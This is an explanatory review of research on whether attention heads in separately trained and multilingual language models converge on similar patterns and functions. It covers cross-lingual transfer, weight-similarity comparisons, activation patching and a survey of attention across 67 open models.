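In *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, Deshpande and Narasimhan used English tasks to fine-tune a BERT trained on Chinese Wikipedia and CamemBERT, a similar model trained on French. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI).

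| Pretraining | SST-2 | MRPC (F1 / accuracy) | QNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.83 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.91 |

De Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2021), in *On the ability of monolingual models to learn language-agnostic representations*, similarly report that German and Portuguese models performed about equally well on English tasks.

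Deshpande and Narasimhan think that pretraining gives attention heads some structure that isn't specific to any language, such as attending to neighbouring tokens or delimiters, and that this structure helps on English tasks. But they didn't measure attention in the Chinese and French models. They state that simple attention patterns are consistent across models trained on different languages, citing Kovaleva and colleagues. But Kovaleva and colleagues studied only English, left other languages to future work, and even suggested that English might produce less varied patterns than other languages because related words, such as subjects and verbs, are often next to each other.

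The scores without pretraining also come from Kovaleva and colleagues, and they suggest that this model learnt almost nothing on QNLI and MRPC. QNLI has two possible answers, so 0.49 is no better than guessing. On MRPC, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of p, the share of pairs that mean the same, and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The published accuracy of 68.3% would give such a model an F1 of 81.2%, exactly the published figure. The large gains on QNLI therefore show that Chinese or French pretraining makes the English task learnable, but the cause could be something other than attention patterns. The gap to English pretraining is also uncertain, since Kovaleva and colleagues' own English BERT scored only 0.84 on QNLI.

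In *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, Chiang and Lee (2020) used masked language modelling to pretrain models of the same design on several kinds of data, then fine-tuned them on English tasks. Their artificial data had no meaning and consisted of nested pairs of identical tokens, as in "a b b a".

| Pretraining data | QNLI | Average of eight GLUE tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
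| Random tokens | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Amino acid sequences | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Program code | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Artificial nested pairs | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Kannada | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Pretraining on nested pairs helped about as much as pretraining on Kannada text. This partly supports Deshpande and Narasimhan, because the artificial data have structure but no meaning. However, predicting a masked token in these data means finding its partner, which may be far away, so heads that attend only to neighbours or delimiters would be of limited use. Even random tokens, which offer no useful context, gave about a quarter of the benefit of English on QNLI. Chiang and Lee used a single seed for fine-tuning, so the small differences are less reliable than the large ones.

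Pretraining also changes the size of a model's weights, which can make later training easier. Wu, Li and Liang (2022) tested this in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* with T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model. They trained it to copy a sequence without its repeated tokens, which gave 65% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining, averaged over six tasks. They then replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained one. This destroyed any attention pattern the model had learnt, but still gave 39% of the benefit. Just lowering one scaling factor before every attention layer gave 21%. The tasks and model were different, so these percentages may not apply to the Chinese and French BERTs.

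Text in different languages can contain the same tokens. French and English share an alphabet and many words, and some English names appear in Chinese text. Chiang and Lee's nested pairs show that a model can benefit without any overlap in meaning, but the vectors that represent the tokens still matter. When the artificial data contained only 50 different tokens, the QNLI score was 0.62. When Chiang and Lee copied the vectors of those 50 tokens to the unused ones before fine-tuning, the score rose to 0.73. The attention layers were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the token vectors.

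Several studies have trained models on synthetic data and then kept only some of the weights. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that attention layers carried the benefit most consistently on algorithmic tasks. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that the feed-forward networks helped more than the attention layers on natural language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which used sequences generated by simple rules on a grid, found instead that resetting the attention layers did the most damage. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) report that attention heads acquired on formal languages remain crucial for syntactic tests after the model has learnt natural language.

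Attention layers thus probably contribute to transfer in some cases, but how much seems to depend on the data. They also contain value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on rather than where it attends. A more direct test of Deshpande and Narasimhan's explanation would be to copy only the query and key matrices from the Chinese BERT into an otherwise untrained model, and compare it with a model given random query and key matrices of the same scale.

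### Do similar languages produce similar weights?

In *Exploring Linguistic Properties of Monolingual BERTs with Typological Classification among Languages*, Ruzzetti, Ranaldi and colleagues (2023) compared the weights of 13 BERT models, each for a different language, to see whether languages with similar grammar have models with similar weights. Eleven of the languages are Indo-European, and the other two are Turkish and Finnish.

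They described each language using features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of how languages differ, with 18 features for syntax, such as whether the object follows the verb, and 12 for morphology, the way words change form. The similarity of two languages is the cosine between their lists of features, which here equals the share of features on which they agree. For example, two languages that agree on 9 of the 18 syntactic features have a syntactic similarity of 0.5.

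To compare weight matrices, they adapted CKA so that it takes both rows and columns into account. Leaving out the step that subtracts column means, their measure for two matrices W₁ and W₂ is

biCKA(W₁, W₂) = (⟨W₁W₁ᵀ, W₂W₂ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₁ᵀW₁, W₂ᵀW₂⟩) / (2 ‖W₁W₁ᵀ‖ ‖W₂W₂ᵀ‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies the matching entries of A and B and adds up the results. Ruzzetti and colleagues calculated this for all 78 pairs of languages, separately for six types of matrix in each of the 12 layers. They then checked whether the pairs had a similar ranking by weights and by grammar.

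For syntax, the highest rank correlation was 0.66, for the attention output matrix in the sixth layer. Correlations also exceeded 0.5 for the output matrices in the fifth and seventh layers and the value matrix in the sixth. For morphology, only the value matrix in the fourth layer had a correlation above 0.5, at 0.55. Ruzzetti and colleagues point out that earlier studies had also found syntactic information in BERT's middle layers.

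The syntactic result is weak evidence about attention patterns because the highest correlations are for value and output matrices, not query and key matrices. However, a query matrix in the first layer gave the highest morphological correlation when Ruzzetti and colleagues compared only languages from two different groups. They don't consider these group comparisons conclusive.

Applying CKA to weight matrices also creates an alignment problem. Ordinary CKA compares two models on the same examples, so each row refers to the same example in both. The rows and columns of a weight matrix stand for positions in a model's internal vectors, and separately trained models have no common order for them. Ruzzetti and colleagues describe no step that aligns the two orders. Suppose W₁ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while W₂ has 1 and 2. These could belong to the same network with its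 positions listed in a different order, yet the formula above gives 0.47 instead of 1.

Without a common order, the score may mostly reflect general properties of the matrices, such as how evenly they stretch vectors in different directions. The amount and kind of training text could affect these properties, and related languages may be more alike in both. Some models may also not have been trained entirely separately. The title of the paper on the Russian model suggests that its developers adapted it from a multilingual one. If so, it could share an order with other models adapted in the same way.

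Ruzzetti and colleagues tried to reduce the differences in training text by further training ten of the models on 50,000 sentences from the European Parliament, translated into all ten languages. The correlations with syntax in the third to seventh layers rose by 0.18 on average. This makes a link with grammar more plausible, though brief extra training can't undo the differences in the original data. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat the 78 pairs as independent when each model appears in 12 of them.

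The correlation depends only on the ranking of the pairs, so even if it is reliable, it can't show whether the models converge. It could be 0.66 whether all 13 models were nearly identical or had little in common.

### An analogy from speech

*Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences* (Gopinath and Rodriguez, 2024) compares attention patterns between separately trained speech models. Each model has 3 layers of 12 heads and learns to reconstruct altered stretches of audio. The study is only an analogy for language models because the tokens are short frames of sound, one every 10 milliseconds, so the heads have no words or delimiters to attend to.

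One model was trained on about 100 hours of Turkish recordings and the other on English recordings. Both developed a wide range of attention heads, including diagonal heads, where frames attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours, vertical heads, where most frames attend to the same few, and global heads, where attention is spread widely. On average, the Turkish model's heads were more vertical and less global and diagonal than the English model's.

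These differences may arise because the English recordings were longer. Gopinath and Rodriguez measured how global a head is by the entropy of its attention, which is higher when attention covers more frames, and how vertical it is by the negative entropy of its average attention. Both entropies can be larger in longer recordings. If the English recordings were about three times as long and the heads were otherwise alike, the English global score would be about 1.1 higher and the vertical score about 1.1 lower, assuming natural logarithms. Both reported differences are 1.07. A head that attends over a fixed number of frames also looks more diagonal in longer recordings, because the diagonal score divides distance by length.

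The researchers expected that vowels might attend more to other vowels in the Turkish model because Turkish has vowel harmony, in which the vowel of a suffix has to match the vowel before it. For example, "of the stamp" is *pulun*, but "of the hand" is *elin*. Attention averaged over the 12 heads of the last layer showed no clear sign of this, although the average could hide one head with this pattern.

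Gopinath and Rodriguez also removed heads of each type while the models identified phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. In both models, removing diagonal heads reduced accuracy the most, to well below its level with no attention heads at all. Removing vertical or global heads had little effect. The two models thus appear to rely on the same type of head, as well as having similar attention patterns. But the Turkish phoneme labels were less precise, and attention raised accuracy only from about 45% to 50% in Turkish, compared with 39% to 71% in English.

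### The same task in an English and a Chinese model

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that separate language models develop heads with the same functions. It compares GPT-2-small with a distilled version of the Chinese model CPM, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The two models compared have the same architecture and number of parameters.

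The task was to complete sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for this in GPT-2, a group of heads that solve the task together:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, with help from previous-token and induction heads.
- S-inhibition heads stop later heads from attending to "Susan".
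- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Zhang and colleagues used path patching to look for such heads. They ran a model on a sentence and on an altered version of it, replaced one head's output on the original with its output on the altered version, and measured how the prediction changed.

Both models contained all of these types of head. When an S-inhibition head was removed from the Chinese model, the name movers promoted both names instead of favouring the correct one, as expected if the removed head had been suppressing the repeated name.

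The circuits also differed. GPT-2 has negative name movers, which make names less likely, while the Chinese model has a copy-suppression head, which makes the repeated name less likely and reads directly from the duplicate-token heads. Both types of head work against copying a name, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds. The Chinese model was also worse at the task. It scored the correct name above the other one in 84.5% of cases, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2, and ranked it first among all tokens in 57.5%, compared with 97.5%.

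This is evidence for the strongest of the four claims, that heads with similar patterns do the same work, but it covers only one task and one model per language. The task favours a similar solution, because any model that solves it has to distinguish the repeated name from the other one. Zhang and colleagues also started from the types of head already known in GPT-2, which makes shared types easier to find than new ones. They give no score for how similar the two circuits are, and without a second English model, we can't tell how much the circuit varies between seeds. The test also depends on the models having been trained separately. Zhang and colleagues say the training was completely independent, but this is worth confirming because developers sometimes start a distilled model from existing weights.

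A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares attention in separate monolingual models, though one may exist. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines how models make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages, but compares languages only within the same model. It summarises how much attention each head gives to words in different roles just before the model predicts the verb's ending. These summaries don't require matching head numbers or identical tokens, so researchers could use them to compare an English model with a separately trained Finnish one. Comparing reruns of each model with different random seeds would give an upper limit on the similarity to expect.

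## One multilingual model reading different languages

In a multilingual model, head 8 of layer 10 is the same head whether the text is Czech or Hindi. Researchers can therefore test whether the model uses the same heads in the same way for several languages without first matching heads, but they can't conclude from the results that separate training runs converge.

Some heads could still become specific to particular languages during training, so languages won't necessarily share heads. The most informative cases are heads that follow grammar or meaning, rather than position, in languages with different word orders.

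### Grammatical trees in multilingual BERT

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, looked for such heads in multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and learnt from Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages, with annotations that link each word to the word it depends on. For every head, they tried to recover these links from the attention weights:

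1. They deleted the rows and columns for [CLS] and [SEP] and converted the pattern to whole words.
2. They multiplied each weight by the weight in the opposite direction. If "York" gives "New" 0.5 and "New" gives "York" 0.2, the pair scores 0.10.
3. A standard algorithm then chose the links with the highest total score that join all the words into a tree.
4. The accuracy is the share of annotated links in that tree, ignoring their direction.

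The baseline links every word to its neighbours. "New York is a city" has four annotated links, one between "New" and "York" and three that connect "York", "is" and "a" to "city". The baseline finds two of them, or 50%. In the Finnish "New York on kaupunki", it finds two of three, or 67%, because no article separates "on" (is) from "kaupunki" (city). Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that a similar effect explains the high baselines for Arabic, Korean and Turkish.

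| Language | Linking neighbours | Best single head | Position of that head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 40% | 53% | Layer 10, head 8 |
| English | 36% | 47% | Layer 10, head 8 |
| Finnish | 42% | 48% | Layer 10, head 8 |
| Spanish | 40% | 50% | Layer 9, head 5 |
| Korean | 55% | 64% | Layer 9, head 2 |
| Hindi | 46% | 48% | Layer 2, head 3 |
| French | 40% | 41% | Layer 2, head 3 |
| Chinese | 41% | 42% | Layer 2, head 3 |

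The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, by 6 points on average. Head 8 of layer 10 was the best in seven: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Polish, Russian and Swedish. Where head 3 of layer 2 came first, it won by only one or two points. Such small margins mean little, because Ravishankar and colleagues chose the best of 144 heads on the same sentences they used to score it.

The model may use its heads similarly for two languages even when the best head differs, since the best head for one could be a close second for the other. Accuracy also rose and fell similarly across the layers in every language. Ravishankar and colleagues couldn't explain why French and Italian scored only 41% when Spanish and Portuguese reached 50%. They suspect the tokenizer affected the results for Chinese and Japanese, because it splits Chinese characters into separate tokens and some heads may be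 combining those tokens into words.

Results for individual relations are more informative. On average across the languages, the best heads found 88% of the links between determiners and nouns and 85% of those between adjectives and nouns. These words are often adjacent, but the heads stayed accurate even in languages where a fixed rule such as "choose the next word" did badly.

The best fixed-position rule finds 39% of subject-verb links in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object often comes between the subject and verb. Head 9 of layer 3 finds 60% in English and 52% in Hindi. A head that followed position alone couldn't do this, so this result is the study's clearest evidence that one head tracks the same relation in languages with different word orders. For objects, the best heads varied much more across languages.

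### Teaching the model to parse

Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned multilingual BERT as a parser on all 18 languages at once. In each run they updated one part of the model and froze the rest, to find out which parts can make attention more tree-like. The table averages their results for the best head in each language.

| Part of BERT updated | Accuracy of the best head, averaged over 18 languages |
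| --- | --- |
| Nothing (before fine-tuning) | 49% |
| Key matrices | 55% |
| Dense layers, which process the output of attention | 60% |
| Query matrices | 63% |
| Key and query matrices | 63% |
| Value matrices | 64% |
| Everything | 66% |

The value matrices did as well as the queries and keys, even though only queries and keys enter the attention weights. Each layer computes its queries and keys from vectors that the values in earlier layers helped to build, so new values in layer 5 can change where a head in layer 11 attends.

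After the run that updated only the values, head 5 of layer 12 was the best head in 15 of the 18 languages. But all the training sentences followed the same annotation scheme, which favors a common solution, so this result isn't evidence that pretraining had already produced one head that works for many languages.

Fine-tuning all of BERT raised English from 47% to 71%, but lowered Japanese from 45% to 42% and Chinese from 42% to 38%. Ravishankar and colleagues appear to have measured these changes on the same sentences they used for fine-tuning, so the gains may be smaller on new text. On separate test sentences, the parsers linked words about equally well whichever part of BERT had changed. Good parsing therefore didn't depend on having the most tree-like attention.

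### How activation patching works

Decoding trees from attention shows where heads attend, but not whether the model's predictions depend on them. Activation patching tests this by moving one head's output from one run of the model to another. It needs two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as these two, which call for different verbs:

- Clean: "The executive that embarrassed the manager", followed by "has".
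- Corrupted: "The executives that embarrassed the manager", followed by "have".

The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the output of every head. Next, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and records its logits for "has" and "have", the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing one head's output at the last position with the stored one. If the logit for "has" rises relative to the logit for "have", the head carries information about the subject's number. The researcher repeats this step for every head.

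Suppose, with invented numbers, that "has" leads "have" by 3 on the clean prompt and trails by 2 on the corrupted one. After patching one head, it trails by only 1. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* expresses the effect as a share of the whole difference:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted) = (−1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2

where Δ is the lead of the correct verb for the clean prompt. A negative recovery means that the head works against this verb. Patching can miss heads that matter equally for both prompts. For example, a head that signals that a verb comes next would have little effect here, because it passes on the same information in both runs.

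### A head for subject number in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, applied activation patching to Gemma 2B, an open causal model from Google. In English, head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb, followed by head 4 of layer 17. Head 7 of layer 17 reduced the model's preference for the correct verb. All three heads had effects in the same direction in Spanish.

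Ferrando and Costa-jussà then examined the output of the first of these heads, which differs between singular and plural subjects mainly along one direction in vector space. They found this direction using only English sentences, then added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with a singular subject. The model switched to the plural verb. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect on sentences with a plural subject. The other likely next words mostly stayed the same, so the change didn't simply disrupt the model.

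This is stronger evidence of sharing than a similar attention pattern, because it shows that the head passes on the same information in the same form. Head 7 of layer 13 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, while the less influential head 4 of layer 17 focuses on the subject. A search for heads that attend from verbs to subjects would therefore probably have found head 4 but missed the more influential head 7.

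Ferrando and Costa-jussà found one head with a similar role in Gemma 7B and another in Gemma 2 2B, each at a different position. This hints that separate training runs converge too, but all three models come from the same developer. Adding or subtracting the English direction also had a weaker effect in Gemma 2 2B, where it reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. English and Spanish are fairly similar, so the result may not hold for more distant language pairs.

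### Agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* extends the comparison to 29 languages and six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the contrasts tested, the verb form depends on the subject in 24 of the languages but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English marks only the third person singular, as in "he speaks".

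The prompts are translations of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He", and the model has to supply the verb form. The study kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly and, for the languages with agreement, only pairs of forms that differ in their last token. It then patched every head on 50 prompts per contrast to map how strongly each head affects the answer, regardless of sign. To compare two languages in the same model, the study correlated their maps.

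| Contrast | Spanish example | Mean correlation between languages, for the two patching directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and second person singular | hablo, hablas | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| First and third person singular | hablo, habla | 0.60 and 0.64 |
| Third person singular and plural | habla, hablan | 0.54 and 0.56 |
| First and third person plural | hablamos, hablan | 0.52 and 0.50 |

The overall mean correlation for languages with agreement is 0.59. For comparison, if two languages each relied equally on two heads out of a thousand and had one of these in common, their maps would have a correlation of about 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.32, so some pairs of languages share far more than others.

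Some of this similarity may have nothing to do with grammatical agreement. A few heads might strongly affect every prediction the model makes, and so appear on every map. Comparing the agreement map with a map for a different task in the same language would show how much correlation these heads cause. Comparing two agreement maps for the same language, made from different verbs, would show the highest correlation to expect between languages.

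When the verb doesn't change for agreement, there are no two forms to compare, so the study also measured how much the logit of the correct form rose. By this measure, languages with agreement were more similar to one another than to languages without it. English was more like the languages with agreement in contrasts where its own verb changes. This was true in all six models, though the size of the difference varied. The study concludes that languages share heads when they require the same grammatical operation.

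That may be right, but noise could also explain the result. If both prompts call for the same verb form, changing the pronoun may barely affect the verb's logit. The map would then contain mostly small, noisy effects, which correlate poorly with any other map. This could lower the scores for Swedish, and for English in the contrasts where the verb stays the same, even if the heads were shared. Comparing two Swedish maps with each other would help separate the explanations.

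The study also compares the 20 heads with the largest effects in each language. It plots the overlap between these sets without stating an average, and describes it as a coarser sign of shared structure than the correlations. Two random sets of 20 from a thousand heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so even a modest overlap would be more than expected by chance.

For heads in the top 20 of both languages, the study compared how each head divides its attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. These three-number profiles had an average similarity of 0.93 between languages, but the measure is too crude for this to be strong evidence that the heads attend to the same grammatical roles. On average, heads gave 0.29 of their attention to the pronoun, 0.02 to the infinitive and 0.69 to the rest in languages with agreement, and 0.18, 0.06 and 0.76 in languages without it.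 The study treats this as a stark contrast, yet the cosine between the two profiles is 0.98. The score of 0.93 is therefore hard to interpret without the score for pairs of different heads.

The fixed prompts also make grammatical role hard to separate from position. The pronoun usually comes just before the verb, so a head that attends to the previous token may appear to track the subject in every language. The results may not carry over to ordinary sentences, a limitation acknowledged in the study. Shared heads may also serve many purposes. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, found heads that improve translation when made to attend to any of several relations between words.

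Across eight checkpoints of a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, attention maps for different languages tended to become more similar during training. For some language pairs, similarity rose early and then levelled off, while for others it rose more gradually. Sharing weights was therefore not enough to make the maps similar from the start. Neither larger models nor models trained to follow instructions consistently had more similar maps.

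### Causes, effects and pronouns

Two other studies compare attention without testing single heads. *Under the Shadow of Babel* examines causal chains such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads" in English and Chinese. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, the model it mainly studies, attention to most parts of the sentence rose and fell at similar layers in both languages. But subjects and the words for "once" and "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs and the words for "then" and "therefore" received more in English.

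The study relates these differences to grammar. Chinese often drops subjects that are clear from context, so a stated subject may carry more information. Attention sinks could explain part of the result for "once", because the word opens the sentence.

It also reversed the chains, so the final effect came first and the cause last. To compare the versions, it recorded how much attention each of the 24 layers gave to the cause, the intermediate effect and the final effect. It then used SVCCA, which measures how well combinations of columns in one table match combinations of columns in another.

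| Versions compared | SVCCA similarity |
| --- | --- |
| English and Chinese, both in the usual order | 0.73 |
| English, usual and reversed order | 0.64 |
| Chinese, usual and reversed order | 0.46 |

Changing the order of the clauses thus affected attention more than changing the language did. The model's accuracy on the reversed chains also fell much further in Chinese, from 91% to about 77%, than in English, where it was still 88.5%. The similarity scores are less precise than they look, because with only 24 rows and three columns, unrelated random numbers would score about 0.3. The study also summed attention across all heads in a layer, so English and Chinese could get the same total from different heads.

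Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, tested whether attention that identifies what a pronoun refers to in one language also does so in others. One of their examples is "The town councilors refused to give the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilors. They measured each head's attention between the pronoun and the two phrases it could refer to. They then trained a simple classifier on one language to pick the correct phrase using these weights, and tested it on five other languages.

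With multilingual BERT, the classifiers averaged 50% to 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With XLM-R-Large, a bigger masked model with 384 heads, they averaged 64% to 67% when trained on English, French, Japanese, Russian or Portuguese. The classifier trained on Chinese did no better than guessing, but it had only 16 sentences to learn from. The other results, such as 69% in Japanese for a classifier trained only on English, show that some heads link pronouns to the right noun in several languages.

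Tikhonov and Ryabinin also claim that a small set of heads is responsible for most of this result. They trained classifiers on only the five heads that mattered most on average across the languages.

| Training language | All 384 heads | Five common heads | Five random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 66.7% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| French | 63.6% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| Japanese | 67.4% | 66.5% | 64.2% |
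| Russian | 65.7% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Portuguese | 67.4% | 66.3% | 64.0% |

Five common heads did almost as well as all 384, but five random heads were less than 3 points behind them in four of the five languages. Much of the information must therefore be available in many other heads. The common heads had a larger advantage in a method that requires no training and chooses the candidate that wins in the most heads. It scored 66% with the common heads and 57% with five random ones. But Tikhonov and Ryabinin had selected the common heads using correct answers from all six languages, including the test languages, which could favour these heads.

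### Heads that matter for only some languages

In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) looked for heads specific to one language pair in a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. The model has 96 heads in its encoder, which reads the source sentence, and 48 cross-attention heads, which let the English words being generated attend to the source. The test sentences had the same English translation in all five languages, so the researchers could compare scores directly across languages.

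They first ranked heads by properties of their attention, such as the average of each token's largest weight. The same heads ranked highly in every language. This is weak evidence of sharing, because a previous-token head has large weights in any language, whether or not translation depends on it.

Their second method was to remove heads one at a time. At each step, they tested removing each remaining head in turn, then permanently dropped the one whose removal lowered BLEU the least. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a human one. Ranking the 96 encoder heads this way takes 4,656 rounds of translation per language. The most important heads were again largely the same for all five languages, and the model could lose about 30% of its heads with little effect on BLEU.

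A few heads differed in importance between languages. One encoder head was very important for Korean but not for Spanish. One cross-attention head was the least important for Korean but quite important for the other four languages. Removing it alone raised the Korean score by 0.03 points and lowered the others by up to 0.5. Korean is the only one of the five that normally puts the verb at the end, so it might need different connections between the source and the English words.

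These exceptions may be partly due to chance. If two heads do the same job, the model can lose either one safely, and tiny differences in BLEU determine which is removed first. The remaining head then looks essential. Two heads could therefore swap places in the removal order between Spanish and Korean even if the model used them identically in both. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in translation quality between removing heads in an order chosen for each language and removing them in one order for all languages.

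Other parts of a model may be more specialised than its attention heads. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a neuron in the feed-forward network of layer 17 that promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. This neuron reads the output of the head that carries subject number in both English and Spanish. A model could therefore use one head to find the subject's number and separate neurons to choose the verb form for each language.

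The evidence is stronger for shared heads than for language-specific ones, but most of these studies were better suited to finding shared heads. A correlation over all heads depends mostly on the few with the largest effects, and averaging over languages favours heads that matter in all of them. A fairer search would use half of the texts to rank heads by how much more they matter in one language than in another. Heads that also stood out on the other half would be good candidates for language-specific heads.

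## A survey of 67 language models

Maiorca and colleagues could compare many models at once because they add up attention over all heads instead of matching heads. Their survey covers 67 open models from 38 families and 28 architectures, with 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters. They ran every model on the same 850 documents, using at most 2,048 tokens of each. The documents came from the Pile, a large collection that includes books, medical abstracts and chat logs, with 50 taken from each of 17 parts.

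### Marginal attention

On a text of n tokens, let Aₕ(i, j) be the weight that token i puts on token j in head h. The head's marginal attention to token j is the average weight that j receives, multiplied by a factor w:

mₕ(j) = wₕ(j) · (1/n) Σᵢ Aₕ(i, j)

The factor wₕ(j) is the length of the vector that the head would write if it attended only to token j. It lowers the score of tokens from which the head passes on very little, such as most attention sinks. If Z is the sum of mₕ(j) over all heads and tokens, there are two ways to summarise a model's attention:

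- Per-token marginal attention, a(j) = Σₕ mₕ(j) / Z, is the share of the total that token j receives.
- Per-head marginal attention, p(h) = Σⱼ mₕ(j) / Z, is the share that comes from head h.

Suppose a causal model with two heads processes the text "New York is". In head 1, each token attends to the one before it, except "New", which can attend only to itself. In head 2, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Head 2 writes vectors half as long as head 1's, so w is 1 in head 1 and 0.5 in head 2. In head 1, "New" receives a weight of 1 from itself and 1 from "York", so its marginal attention is 2/3, or 0.67.

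| | New | York | is | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Head 2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Both heads | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| Per-token marginal attention | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The per-head marginal attention is 1.00/1.50, or 0.67, for head 1 and 0.33 for head 2.

### Agreement about tokens

After the corrections for tokenizers and position described earlier, a model's per-token values on a document had an average rank correlation of 0.867 with the consensus, the mean of the other 66 models. The correlation between individual models was 0.761. Both figures dropped to about 0.015 when the values being compared came from different documents.

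The first two figures describe the same amount of agreement. Averaging many models cancels out most of what is peculiar to each, so a model will agree better with the consensus than with another single model. Suppose each model's values consist of a shared signal plus independent noise, and two models correlate at r. The correlation between one model and the average of k others is then

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

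With r = 0.761 and k = 66, this gives 0.870, which is very close to the measured 0.867.

The seed ceiling of 0.942 for Pythia-410M comes from correlating each rerun with the average of the other nine, whereas two single reruns had a correlation of 0.900. The survey's consensus figure of 0.867 is 0.075 below the ceiling. The gap between single models is almost twice as large, at 0.139, and is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how many models are averaged. Separately developed models therefore agree a good deal about which tokens receive attention, but clearly less than reruns do. Part of the gap may come from tokenizers, since the reruns all use the same one.

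The survey also groups pairs of models by what they have in common.

| What the two models have in common | Pairs | Mean correlation | Middle 90% of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One is the instruction-tuned version of the other | 12 | 0.968 | 0.924–0.993 |
| One is a vision model built from the other | 3 | 0.941 | 0.928–0.951 |
| Same family and data, different size | 22 | 0.889 | 0.807–0.945 |
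| Same Pythia model, different seed | 225 | 0.821 | 0.628–0.933 |
| Same architecture, different developer | 28 | 0.788 | 0.693–0.896 |
| Different developer, data and tokenizer | 85 | 0.755 | 0.547–0.868 |

The average for different seeds looks low because it includes models with as few as 14 million parameters, whose reruns agree less. Instruction tuning changes a model's per-token attention less than a new seed does, even compared with the 0.900 correlation between seeds for Pythia-410M. Sharing an architecture seems to make little difference. Models from different developers had a correlation of 0.788 if they had the same architecture, only 0.033 more than models that also differed in data and tokenizer. The correlations within each group vary by much more than that.

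### Where the agreement comes from

Attention sinks can't explain much of this agreement. In a rank correlation, a token that receives 50 times the average attention counts for no more than any other token at the top of the ranking. Excluding all punctuation from the comparison raised the correlation with the consensus from 0.867 to 0.871, and excluding whitespace as well raised it to 0.873. On punctuation alone, the correlation was 0.865. Leaving out the factor w also made little difference (0.861).

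The models agreed less on text without normal linguistic structure. Maiorca and colleagues generated documents made of one short sentence repeated, random DNA letters or rows of random symbols. The correlation between two models on these documents was only 0.41. They also scrambled ordinary text for models that use Pythia's tokenizer. Without the factor w, the correlation with the consensus was 0.83 on the original documents, 0.72 when the words were in random order and 0.60 on random tokens.

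A lot of agreement therefore remains when the text has no meaning or grammar, and some of it must come from the tokens themselves. The scrambled documents covered fewer characters, so the size of the drop to 0.60 is uncertain.

Maiorca and colleagues tested which properties of a word predict the consensus on how much attention it receives, using 550 documents of English prose. Grammatical role was the best single predictor, followed by surface features such as length and capitalisation, then how predictable and how common the word is. Together with the word's position, these properties gave a correlation of 0.52 with the consensus, compared with 0.88 for a typical model, so they explain only part of what the models share.

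The agreement develops during training. Maiorca and colleagues compared 28 checkpoints of Pythia-410M with four finished models from other families. The correlation stayed near zero until Pythia predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses only the preceding token. Most of the rise came before step 8,000 of 143,000, and the final correlation was 0.84. The evidence comes from one training run, compared on 60 short passages, but it suggests that models acquire the shared pattern early, while their predictions can still improve considerably.

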